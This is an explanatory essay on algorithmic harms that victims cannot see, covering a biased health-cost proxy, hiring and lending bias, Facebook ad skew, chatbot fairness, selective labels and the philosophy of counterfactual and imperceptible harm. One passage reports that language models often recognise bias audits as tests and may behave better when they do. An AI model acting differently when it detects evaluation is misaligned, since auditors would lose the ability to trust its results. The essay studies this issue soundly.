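Detecting smaller gaps requires far more records, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. To detect a gap of 0.6 percentage points in a system that accepts about half its applicants, an analyst would need more than 100,000 people per group. Few employers have that many applicants, although a company that sells screening software to hundreds of employers may.

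The analyst also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and operators often don't record this. The test detects a gap without explaining it. If group B applicants have less relevant experience, a system that measures experience correctly will accept fewer of them. One way to check whether something is wrong is to compare people the system rates as equal and see whether they really are.

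### Spending as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the United States were using to help choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the algorithm scored each patient's risk. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

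The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

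The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, work and childcare that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. The objective was misspecified because it used spending as a proxy for illness, and spending understates how ill Black patients are.

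The researchers then trained three algorithms on the same kind of data that differed only in what they predicted. When the algorithm predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide than the simulation's 46.5% to what a redesign could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year concerned, which an algorithm would have to predict.

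### Why no patient could have noticed

Even if a Black patient at this hospital knew her exact score and that she had narrowly missed the cut-off, she would have to know how ill patients with similar scores were to suspect a problem, and their medical records are confidential. If a White friend in the programme told her that he had fewer conditions than she did, this would be weak evidence, because the difference of one condition is an average, and some White patients outside the programme were also sicker than some Black patients in it.

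If she had contested the decision anyway, the review would probably have gone against her. A reviewer could have confirmed that her diagnoses and bills were correct and that the score predicted her spending well. Checking the score more carefully against the spending it was supposed to predict would have made the decision look better.

Her doctor was not much more likely to notice than she was. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors knew their patients and could override the ranking, but each saw only a small part of it.

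To find the pattern, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the algorithm's scores, each patient's race as recorded by the hospital, the insurance claims, and separate measures of health such as diagnoses and blood tests. They also had to know that the algorithm predicted cost. Outsiders rarely get all of this. An analyst with everything except the health measures would have compared predicted with actual spending and found almost no difference between the races.

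After the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the algorithm predicted a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the manufacturer was Optum, which thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one input to the choice of patients and the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures at this hospital count against that defence. Another report in the database says New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. The regulators' challenge came after the pooled analysis and relied on it.

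### Health care since the study

The scores in the study are more than ten years old, and the rules and methods of health care have changed since then. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its nondiscrimination rule to tools that support decisions about patients. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's note, explains that the rule covers both software and paper flowcharts, including those used to determine who is eligible for certain care. Health providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that the department's reorganisation and changed priorities made enforcement uncertain.

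A federal court has since struck down the parts of the rule that concern gender identity. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect, and the list of cancelled provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the section on decision tools. So the duty still exists, but Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

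KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that medical specialties have also been abandoning tools that use race as an explicit input. That reform addresses a different problem, because a doctor can find a race adjustment by reading the formula, while the algorithm in the 2019 study had no race input to remove.

Detecting a bad proxy now takes less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) revisits the health-cost example and describes a method that can identify the biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. An analyst still needs each patient's race and a better measure of health to compare with cost.

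Spending is still a common prediction target. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) reports as progress that AI models found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods. This shows that people in the industry still use "high-risk" and "high-cost" almost interchangeably, though it doesn't show that the new models treat Black patients worse. The formulas that set payments to private Medicare plans raise a related concern. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) recommends changing them so that they stop reinforcing existing disparities in spending.

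### Whether people used to notice discrimination

Someone who brings a discrimination claim under European Union law must show that a particular harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that the group does worse than others in a similar situation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that the law has relied on victims' intuition to bring such cases. People could see which colleagues got promoted, or compare prices in a supermarket. Prejudiced managers and biased workplace habits were also signs of discrimination.

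Wachter and colleagues argue that automated systems remove these cues. A woman who knows the rule, such as a minimum height for warehouse staff, can use statistics to challenge it. If software sorts her by hundreds of attributes, she doesn't know the rule, who else it put in her category, or how it treated everyone else. The categories may not resemble any group she would think to compare. Wachter and colleagues conclude that courts need standard statistical evidence and propose a measure for it, conditional demographic disparity.

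They are right that the law depends on someone suspecting discrimination, but it doesn't follow that people used to notice most discrimination by humans.

Hiring studies suggest that applicants often could not have noticed a racial disparity in how employers treated them. Researchers send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two well-known American examples. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and about 9.7% of those with distinctively White names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. For that study, Gao and colleagues put the racial gap within employers at 1.6 percentage points, while *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany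 and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gives the overall gap as 2.1%.

A Black applicant in Boston who heard nothing back could have done the same calculation as the woman from group B. Employers ignored 93.5% of applicants with names like hers and 90.3% of those with White names, a ratio of 1.035, so her suspicion would have risen from 10% to 10.3%. Human recruiters were discriminating considerably, since a White name brought 50% more callbacks, but a single applicant had slightly less evidence of it than she would have had under the invented biased system.

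The argument about lost cues is strong for promotions and pay, where colleagues see one another every day, and for loans, which borrowers once requested in person from a bank officer who might reveal something by accident. It is much weaker for the first screening of job applications, because a recruiter who silently put a CV aside gave the applicant no cues either.

Automation can also make discrimination easier to find. A human recruiter may not remember why she rejected someone, but software can keep every input and score. An investigator can also give the software the same application under different names, thousands of times if necessary. But both methods require access, and Wachter and colleagues warn that companies may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property or avoid being sued. An applicant has only her own records. Automation therefore helps people find discrimination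 if they can pool decisions or run the system, but those subject to the decisions usually can't do either.

### Loans that were too expensive for women

Intuition can mislead people as well as fail them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Software decided whether to lend and at what price, without using race or gender. The researchers compared how profitable the loans to each group had been. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A higher return from one group suggests its members paid too much for the risk they posed.

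Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers traced the differences at least partly to errors in predicting risk. The lender's model apparently overestimated the risk that women would default and underestimated it for Black borrowers. A woman may well have paid too much without suspecting it. A Black borrower who suspected that this lender was overcharging her because of her race would probably have been wrong.

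On a three-year loan of $10,000, a difference of 0.8 percentage points in the yearly interest rate comes to only about $4 a month. A woman couldn't detect the problem by comparing her rate with a male friend's, because his might be higher or lower for good reasons. The researchers could find it only by comparing rates with three years of repayments.

This evidence has limits. The lender did not share its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same data. US law generally bars lenders from recording applicants' race or gender for such loans, so the researchers used estimates based on names and addresses. The study covers one lender, and because it examines only loan prices, it doesn't show whether that lender wrongly refused people. But borrowers' default rates at each interest rate showed the same pattern as the substitute score, which makes the explanation more credible.

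Finding the pattern did not make it easy to repair. Coots and colleagues show that a model that took race and gender into account would predict defaults correctly for every group, but fair lending law forbids lenders from using such a model. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised the rate for women by 1.5 points.

### Small gaps in hiring by language models

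Employers increasingly use large language models, the AI behind chatbots, to screen applications. Gao and colleagues tested 14 of these models with the paired-application method, asking each whether to call back the candidates in 24,024 matched pairs. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Models released since 2024 showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names. The largest of these gaps was 3.01 points, in a small model from Meta that called back about 42% of candidates. If an applicant with a White name thought there was a 10% chance that this model was biased against her, a rejection could raise her estimate to about 10.5%.

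Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models from 2026 on hiring, lending and medical triage, using more than 40,000 requests. They found no reliable difference in any of 36 comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 points, well within chance. These results are encouraging for those models, but the study could have missed small effects, and it used only names to signal race and gender.

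A model might treat applicants better when it recognises a test for bias, which makes such tests harder to rely on. In the same study, models asked to rank applications that were identical except for the names ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The study therefore also included rankings in which the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality. The models rarely described these as tests, and there was still no clear racial gap in the rankings.

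The order of the applications did affect the rankings. Among four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any the researchers measured for race or gender. Applicants don't know their place in the list, and people who happened to be listed third will never recognise one another as a group with a shared complaint.

A small bias can matter more when many employers share it. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination by human employers varied greatly from company to company, so an applicant treated unfairly by one could do better at another. Bone and colleagues examined whether applicants would lose this chance if language models made the choice. They gave ten openly available models a choice between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and compared each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach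 a model to follow instructions. After post-training, models were 3.6% less likely to choose candidates over 45. The share of candidates rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

The models probably agreed more because they had become better at judging qualifications, which would mean much of the rise isn't due to bias. But Bone and colleagues attribute the inequality between groups mainly to age. The models were fairly small and chose between invented candidates, so commercial hiring tools may behave differently. Still, an older applicant rejected by ten employers would naturally think each had separately judged her not good enough, when a bias shared by the employers' software could be partly responsible.

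A model can show no overall gap between groups and still make many individual decisions that depend on a name. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. But across 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, the model gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775. It preferred the White name 871 times and the Black name 904 times, so the effects almost cancelled out, and an employer who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. Some of these differences may be random, because the models don't always give the same answer twice.

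## Better alternatives the person never sees

Researchers who send a hiring model the same application under two names can compare its decisions. A real candidate applies under one name and sees only that decision, so if the other name would have gotten her an interview, she loses it without any sign of the loss.

Her loss depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person had the system acted differently:

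loss = how well off she would have been − how well off she is

Nobody can observe both what happened to a person and what would have happened to that same person at the same time under an alternative. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A shopper can at least look for another shopper's receipt to compare prices, but here the comparison is with the same person in a situation that never arose.

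The information a person lacks differs from case to case. A job seeker doesn't know she has missed a benefit if a platform never shows her an advert for a job she would have taken. A chatbot user who gets a reasonable answer has no comparison if she doesn't know that a man would have got a different one. And when a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the repayment never happens, so nobody can observe it.

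### Adverts that go to someone else

Each time Facebook can show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click to advertise an electrician's job, and Facebook predicts that 1% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1.6 cents for a woman. If a shoe advert worth 1.8 cents competes for the same screens, Facebook shows every man the job advert and every woman the shoe advert. Real auctions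 have many competitors and the results are less stark, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still become a large difference in who hears about a job. This can happen even when the employer wants to reach both sexes and nobody at Facebook decides to leave women out.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test whether this happens. They advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack to lawyer, with five pictures for each. All the adverts ran at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so competition from other advertisers could not explain differences between them. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one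 that was 75% Black. The audiences for housing adverts ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black.

The researchers then tested whether Facebook was reacting to users' clicks or predicting them. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When the target audience was the whole United States, Facebook still showed the male pictures to an audience that was about 60% men, and the female pictures to one that was about 45% men. Users couldn't see the pictures, so their responses could not have caused the difference. Facebook's software had apparently classified the images.

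An advertiser's budget also affected who saw an advert. When identical adverts ran on different budgets, men made up more than 55% of the audience on very small budgets and less than 45% on large ones. Other advertisers were probably bidding more for women, so an employer with little to spend could reach mostly men without intending to.

Facebook could defend some of this by saying it shows jobs to people who are qualified for them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different proportions of male and female workers. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales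 staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If Facebook were matching people to jobs by qualification, both adverts in a pair should have reached the same mix of people.

In all nine Facebook trials, three for each pair of adverts, the advert for the company with more female staff reached a larger share of women. On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials showed a statistically significant gap, and it was barely significant. LinkedIn doesn't report the gender of an advert's audience, so the researchers inferred it from location, which was missing for 31% to 43% of recipients. Even so, the contrast suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without reproducing existing gender differences between companies' workforces.

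In these trials, the researchers asked Facebook to get as many job applications as possible. When they instead asked it to show the adverts to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but still appeared in at least two of the three trials for each pair. The advertiser's choice of objective therefore explains part of the skew, and Facebook's own choices explain the rest.

Neither experiment measured how many people missed out on a job. Most women who never saw the Domino's advert would presumably not have applied. The few who would have applied and got the job have no way to find out, because they cannot easily see the adverts that Facebook shows to other people. Ali and colleagues contrast this with magazines aimed at other people, which a reader can buy.

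### Regulators and the missing adverts

Organisations that could run tests or investigate have brought the main legal challenges. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* describes a case over housing adverts that started with a complaint initiated by the housing secretary, not by a user who had missed out on a flat. In a June 2022 settlement, Facebook's owner, Meta, paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to build a "variance reduction system", which changes the bids on a housing advert while it runs to bring its audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Department of Justice.

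The settlement defines variance as the share of an advert's showings that would have to move from one group to another to match the mix of people eligible to see it. If men and women should each get half the showings and women get 60%, the variance is 10%. Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical adverts, switching it on for one advert in each pair by labelling that advert as housing. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

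Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it reduced racial skew much less than it did for housing adverts. With no label, an advert for a hair product reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. Labelling it as a housing advert lowered that share to 43% to 44%, but labelling it as a job or credit advert lowered it only to 55% to 60%, so most of the skew remained.

The system also created a new loss that nobody could see. On average, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people when it was on, and reaching a given number of people cost 12% more. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert in four of six comparisons. A user who would have seen an advert for a flat under the old system but doesn't under the new one has no more reason to complain than the people the old system left out. The researchers avoided most of this trade-off by simply splitting the advertiser's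 budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

Their most worrying criticism concerns the target itself. Because the settlement counts showings and not people, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The settlement also lets a fixed share of adverts miss the target, whatever their size. Using data on political adverts, the researchers calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19%, nearly 79% of showings would be exempt. They don't show that Meta does this. But the outside reviewer relies on figures that Meta supplies and runs no test adverts, so it would struggle to check the data behind them.

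*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains why an earlier reform, which removed advertisers' options to target people by group, was not enough. The reform prevents deliberate exclusion, but the platform can still skew who sees an ad when the advertiser chooses a balanced audience.

In Europe, the human rights organisation Global Witness ran similar tests. It paid Facebook to show real vacancies with neutral wording and pictures, and Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men and teaching jobs mostly to women. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the tests in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its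 algorithm, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The institute found discrimination by gender but not by age. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira notes that the institute accepted that the tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination. The complainants therefore did not need to find a woman who would have become a mechanic. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would change, according to NDTV. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

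### The answer another user would have got

A chatbot may have its user's name from an earlier conversation or from a CV she pasted in. If the name affects the answer, she sees only the version written for her.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences in OpenAI's own models. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to people it judges, such as job applicants. The researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had the models answer them again as if they came from users with names typical of different genders and races. Another language model compared the answers, partly so that fewer people would have to read private chats.

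A single pair of answers proves little, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. When a user asked for five "ECE" projects, for instance, it sometimes suggested projects in education and sometimes in engineering. Suppose that it suggests education half the time whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case. If women got education 60% of the time and men 50%, the result would be

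0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

which is simply the gap between 60% and 50%.

By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs across a random selection of English messages. Rates were higher for story requests, at above 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and below 1% for the others. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. They also found that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

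Some differences were too slight to see in any pair of answers. One group might get simpler language slightly more often, for example, and the researchers could detect such patterns only across several thousand chats. A user would need nearly 400 answers under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting even a gap of 60% against 50% at the usual 5% significance level. She would also have to keep her wording the same, because changing "5" to "some" in the ECE request made the difference between the names disappear.

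These results are mostly reassuring about the models of 2024, which are now several generations old. But OpenAI was studying its own product with private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the exact test. Human raters agreed less closely with the model used to compare responses on race than on gender. The test also changed only the name, so it could not detect differences in how a chatbot responds to the way people write. The 2026 hiring tests by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran cannot replace this kind of test, because a model that ranks CVs evenly could still give its own users different advice.

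### Borrowers who would have repaid

When a lender refuses someone, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or "label", that it can learn from.

Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from salaried workers and 500 from freelancers, and 90% of each group would repay. Its model correctly estimates a 90% chance of repayment for each salaried worker, but it was trained on few freelancers and estimates only 70% for each of them. The lender requires at least 80%, so it approves every salaried worker and refuses every freelancer.

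| Group | Would repay | Would default | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, approved | 450 | 50 | 450 repaid, 50 defaulted |
| Freelance, refused | 450 | 50 | 500 refusals |

At the end of the year, the lender checks its model against the loans it made. The model predicted that 90% of borrowers would repay and 90% did, so it looks accurate. The lender also refused 450 people who would have repaid, but its records can't show these mistakes because they contain repayment data only for the loans it made.

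The lender then retrains the model on the new data. If it leaves out applicants without an outcome, it has no new evidence about freelancers that could change the 70% estimate. If it counts refusals as defaults, the new data will suggest that no freelancers repay, and the estimate will get worse.

The lender does correct mistakes in the other direction. If the model had estimated that 95% of freelancers would repay when only 60% would, the lender would have approved them, lost money and lowered the estimate. Over several rounds of retraining, the lender therefore removes estimates that are too generous and keeps those that are too harsh. An employer has the same problem, since it can't see how well the candidates it never hired would have done the job.

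A freelancer who contests her refusal cannot supply the missing repayment record either. All 500 freelancers can say that they would have repaid, and 450 would be right, but a reviewer who checks the lender's records will find nothing to support them. Some may have other evidence, such as loans they repaid elsewhere. Without such evidence, the lender can only find out who would repay by lending to some people its model would refuse.

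### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial only partly solves the problem of the unseen alternative. An operator assigns people at random to an old system or a new one and compares the results. The comparison shows the average effect of the change, but not how many people the change made worse off.

Suppose a job centre tests a new program for matching people with vacancies. Under the old program 60% find work within six months, and under the new one 70% do. Assume that the trial is so large that chance plays no part in these figures. If we could see what would happen to each person under both programs, everyone would belong to one of four groups:

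- a% would find work under either program;
- b% would find work only under the new one;
- h% would find work only under the old one, so the change harms them;
- n% would find work under neither.

The trial gives two equations, and the four shares must add up to 100:

a + h = 60

a + b = 70

a + b + h + n = 100

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b − h = 10. The new program helps ten percentage points more people than it harms, but h could still be large. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives h + n = 30, so h must be between 0 and 30, and every value in that range fits the trial equally well.

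| | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | Most possible harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work under either (a) | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Work only under the new program (b) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Work only under the old program (h) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Work under neither (n) | 30% | 15% | 0% |

A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of both percentages. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves the general result. If p₀ is the rate of good outcomes under the old system and p₁ the rate under the new one, the share harmed lies between

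max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The upper limit exists because a harmed person must have a good outcome under the old system and a bad one under the new. These limits can't be narrowed without more information. If half of users click under each version of a website, the change may have harmed nobody or as many as half of all users.

Complaints would not help anyone tell which column of the table is correct. In every column, 30 people in 100 fail to find work under the new program. In the first column, none of those 30 would have done better under the old program, and in the last column, all of them would have. Their experience is the same in both cases, so they have the same reasons to complain or stay silent.

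Knowing more about people can narrow the range. Suppose half the participants are under 40, and the new program raises their success rate from 50% to 90% but lowers the older half's rate from 70% to 50%. The averages are still 60% and 70%. But at least 20% of the older half, or 10% of everyone, must have failed to find a job they would otherwise have found. This raises the lower limit from 0% to 10%, although the trial still doesn't show who those people are.

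Kallus applied this to an experiment in France that offered unemployed people standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a government might reasonably have made the switch to save money. Without information about the participants, the data were consistent with nobody losing from the switch. Once Kallus accounted for participants' pre-trial characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, so the switch would leave some people without work who would have found it under private counselling.

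These calculations treat each person as having a fixed result under each program. But finding a job also depends on luck, and some people counted as harmed may have had bad luck under one program and good luck under the other. If the two results were independent, 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of people would count as harmed. An operator should therefore not read h as the number of people for whom the new program is generally worse.

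### Whether an unseen loss is a harm

A person can be harmed without becoming worse off than she was before. If a hospital loses a patient's test results and she recovers a month later than she would have, the hospital has harmed her, even though her health improved every day. Similarly, a woman who never sees a job advert keeps the same work and income, but that doesn't show that she merely missed an improvement and wasn't harmed.

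Philosophers usually handle such cases with the counterfactual comparative account, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, a person is harmed if she is worse off than she would have been had the other party not acted. The patient's late recovery is therefore a harm, because she would have recovered sooner without the hospital's mistake.

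The advert is a harder case because the woman would not have seen the job if Facebook had done nothing either, so on a literal reading Facebook did her no harm. *Counterfactual harm* avoids this conclusion by comparing the outcome with that of a chosen default action or policy, which need not be inaction. If the default is to deliver job adverts without regard to sex, a woman who would have seen the advert and got the job has suffered a loss.

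The disagreement is therefore about the default, which a definition of harm cannot settle alone. The law sometimes sets one, as equal treatment law does for job adverts, and the Dutch institute could apply it without knowing what any particular woman had missed. The refused freelancer has a weaker claim because nobody owes her a loan, but she can reasonably expect the lender to estimate her risk correctly. The objection is convincing for film recommendations, where there may be no default at all. Some better film nearly always exists, and counting every failure to find it as a harm would leave the word with little meaning.

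The counterfactual account also has trouble when several systems would each have produced the same result. Suppose an employer's CV filter rejects a woman because of her age, and the online test that follows would have rejected her for the same reason. She would not have got the job even if the filter had let her through, so the account implies that the filter did not harm her. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a definition that can treat the filter's decision as harmful, because it is based on what actually caused the bad outcome and compares that outcome with a default level of wellbeing. An employer trying to find the bias might also conclude that the filter was harmless, because switching off only the filter would leave the woman no better off.

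## Harms too small or too late to trace

People sometimes know exactly how a system should have treated them but have too little at stake to complain. Suppose a phone company's billing software wrongly adds $2 to the bills of five million customers. Anyone who reads her bill closely can see the mistake. The customers lose $10 million in total, but getting $2 back isn't worth an hour of any one customer's time.

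In Shavell's terms, the claim costs more than it returns, even for someone who is certainly right. If customers value an hour at $15, each would need a subsidy of more than $13 to make claiming worthwhile. Subsidising all five million would cost more than $65 million to recover $10 million.

A few customers will complain anyway, out of annoyance or principle. If one in 100,000 does, the company gets 50 complaints, and someone who read them together could find the fault in the software. But each complaint is so cheap to settle that a sensible call-centre worker refunds the $2 and closes the case, which satisfies the customer but leaves the software unchanged.

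US law addresses this problem through the class action, in which one customer sues on behalf of all five million and the lawyers take their fee from the total. But many consumer contracts now require customers to settle disputes one by one in private arbitration. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the company could enforce a clause barring them from a class action. The dissenting judges argued that no rational lawyer would take a case for a share of $30.22.

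### Effects nobody can feel

A $2 charge appears on the bill, but other effects are too small for anyone to perceive, and philosophers disagree about whether these can be harms.

The best-known case is the "harmless torturers", from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Sanchez retells it, a thousand victims are each strapped to a machine. In the first version, each torturer turns a switch that puts one victim in agony. In the second, each torturer turns a dial that slightly increases the current in all thousand machines. No victim can feel the effect of one dial, but once all the torturers have turned their dials, every victim is in the same agony as in the first version. Parfit thought the torturers act just as wrongly in the second version. In his view, it is not enough to ask whether an act does harm on its own.

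Software companies could end up in the torturers' position without meaning any harm. Suppose a woman has 60 apps on her phone, and each learns to send her one more notification a day because this makes people open the app more often. She wouldn't notice if one app stopped, but together the extra notifications leave her unable to concentrate. She knows something is wrong but has nobody to blame, because each company can reply that she would feel no better without its notification.

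That reply relies on the no-difference argument, which holds that an act is permissible if it makes no difference the victim could notice, because it then doesn't make the victim worse off. Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticises Parfit's reasons for believing in imperceptible harms, though without defending torturers. One objection is that Parfit takes pain as the model for harm in general. Another is that he assumes comparisons of pain are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as bad as B, and B at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. A long series of imperceptible steps casts doubt on this assumption. Zero current seems at least as bad as one notch, since they feel the same, and one notch seems at least as bad as two. By transitivity, zero current would be at least as bad as a thousand notches, which is absurd.

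One response is that some step must make the victim worse off after all. Shelly Kagan took this view in 2011 and concluded that each act has at least a small chance of being the one that does the damage. Julia Nefsky replied that he had too quickly dismissed the possibility of a series in which no single step adds pain.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, offers a reply that doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. He imagines one victim and a machine with levels from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is horrible. The victim cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. The no-difference argument then needs two claims:

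- raising the machine by one level never makes the victim worse off;
- an act is permissible if it leaves the victim no worse off in every possible situation.

Elga uses a lottery to show that these two claims can't both be true. The lottery sets the machine to a number from 0 to 999, and a bystander can add 1 to it. Whatever the draw, adding 1 raises the machine by a single level, so the two claims imply that it is permissible. Elga also assumes that if it is permissible to do this to the victim, it isn't worse for him.

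But the extra 1 clearly does make things worse for him. Without it, he has an equal chance of every level from 0 to 999, and with it, an equal chance of every level from 1 to 1,000. His chances of levels 1 to 999 are the same either way, so the extra 1 only replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain with a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible pain. At least one of the two claims must therefore be false.

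This argument seems convincing, though it doesn't settle which claim is false. Perhaps some step harms the victim without his noticing, or perhaps an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. Elga also sets aside a different defence, that the chance of making a difference is too small to matter. But his argument still refutes the simplest form of the app companies' reply, and it affects how an operator should count small harms. If a slow-loading page wastes one second a day for each of ten million users, the operator is wasting about 2,800 hours of their time daily. It can't treat this as zero just because no user would notice a second.

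### Extra cases of a common illness

Serious harms can be just as hard to trace if they arrive late and have other possible causes. Suppose a million people work with a chemical. Without it, 2% of them, or 20,000 people, would develop a certain disease within twenty years. The chemical raises the figure to 3%, or 30,000. The disease is then 1.5 times as common with the exposure as without it, a ratio called the relative risk.

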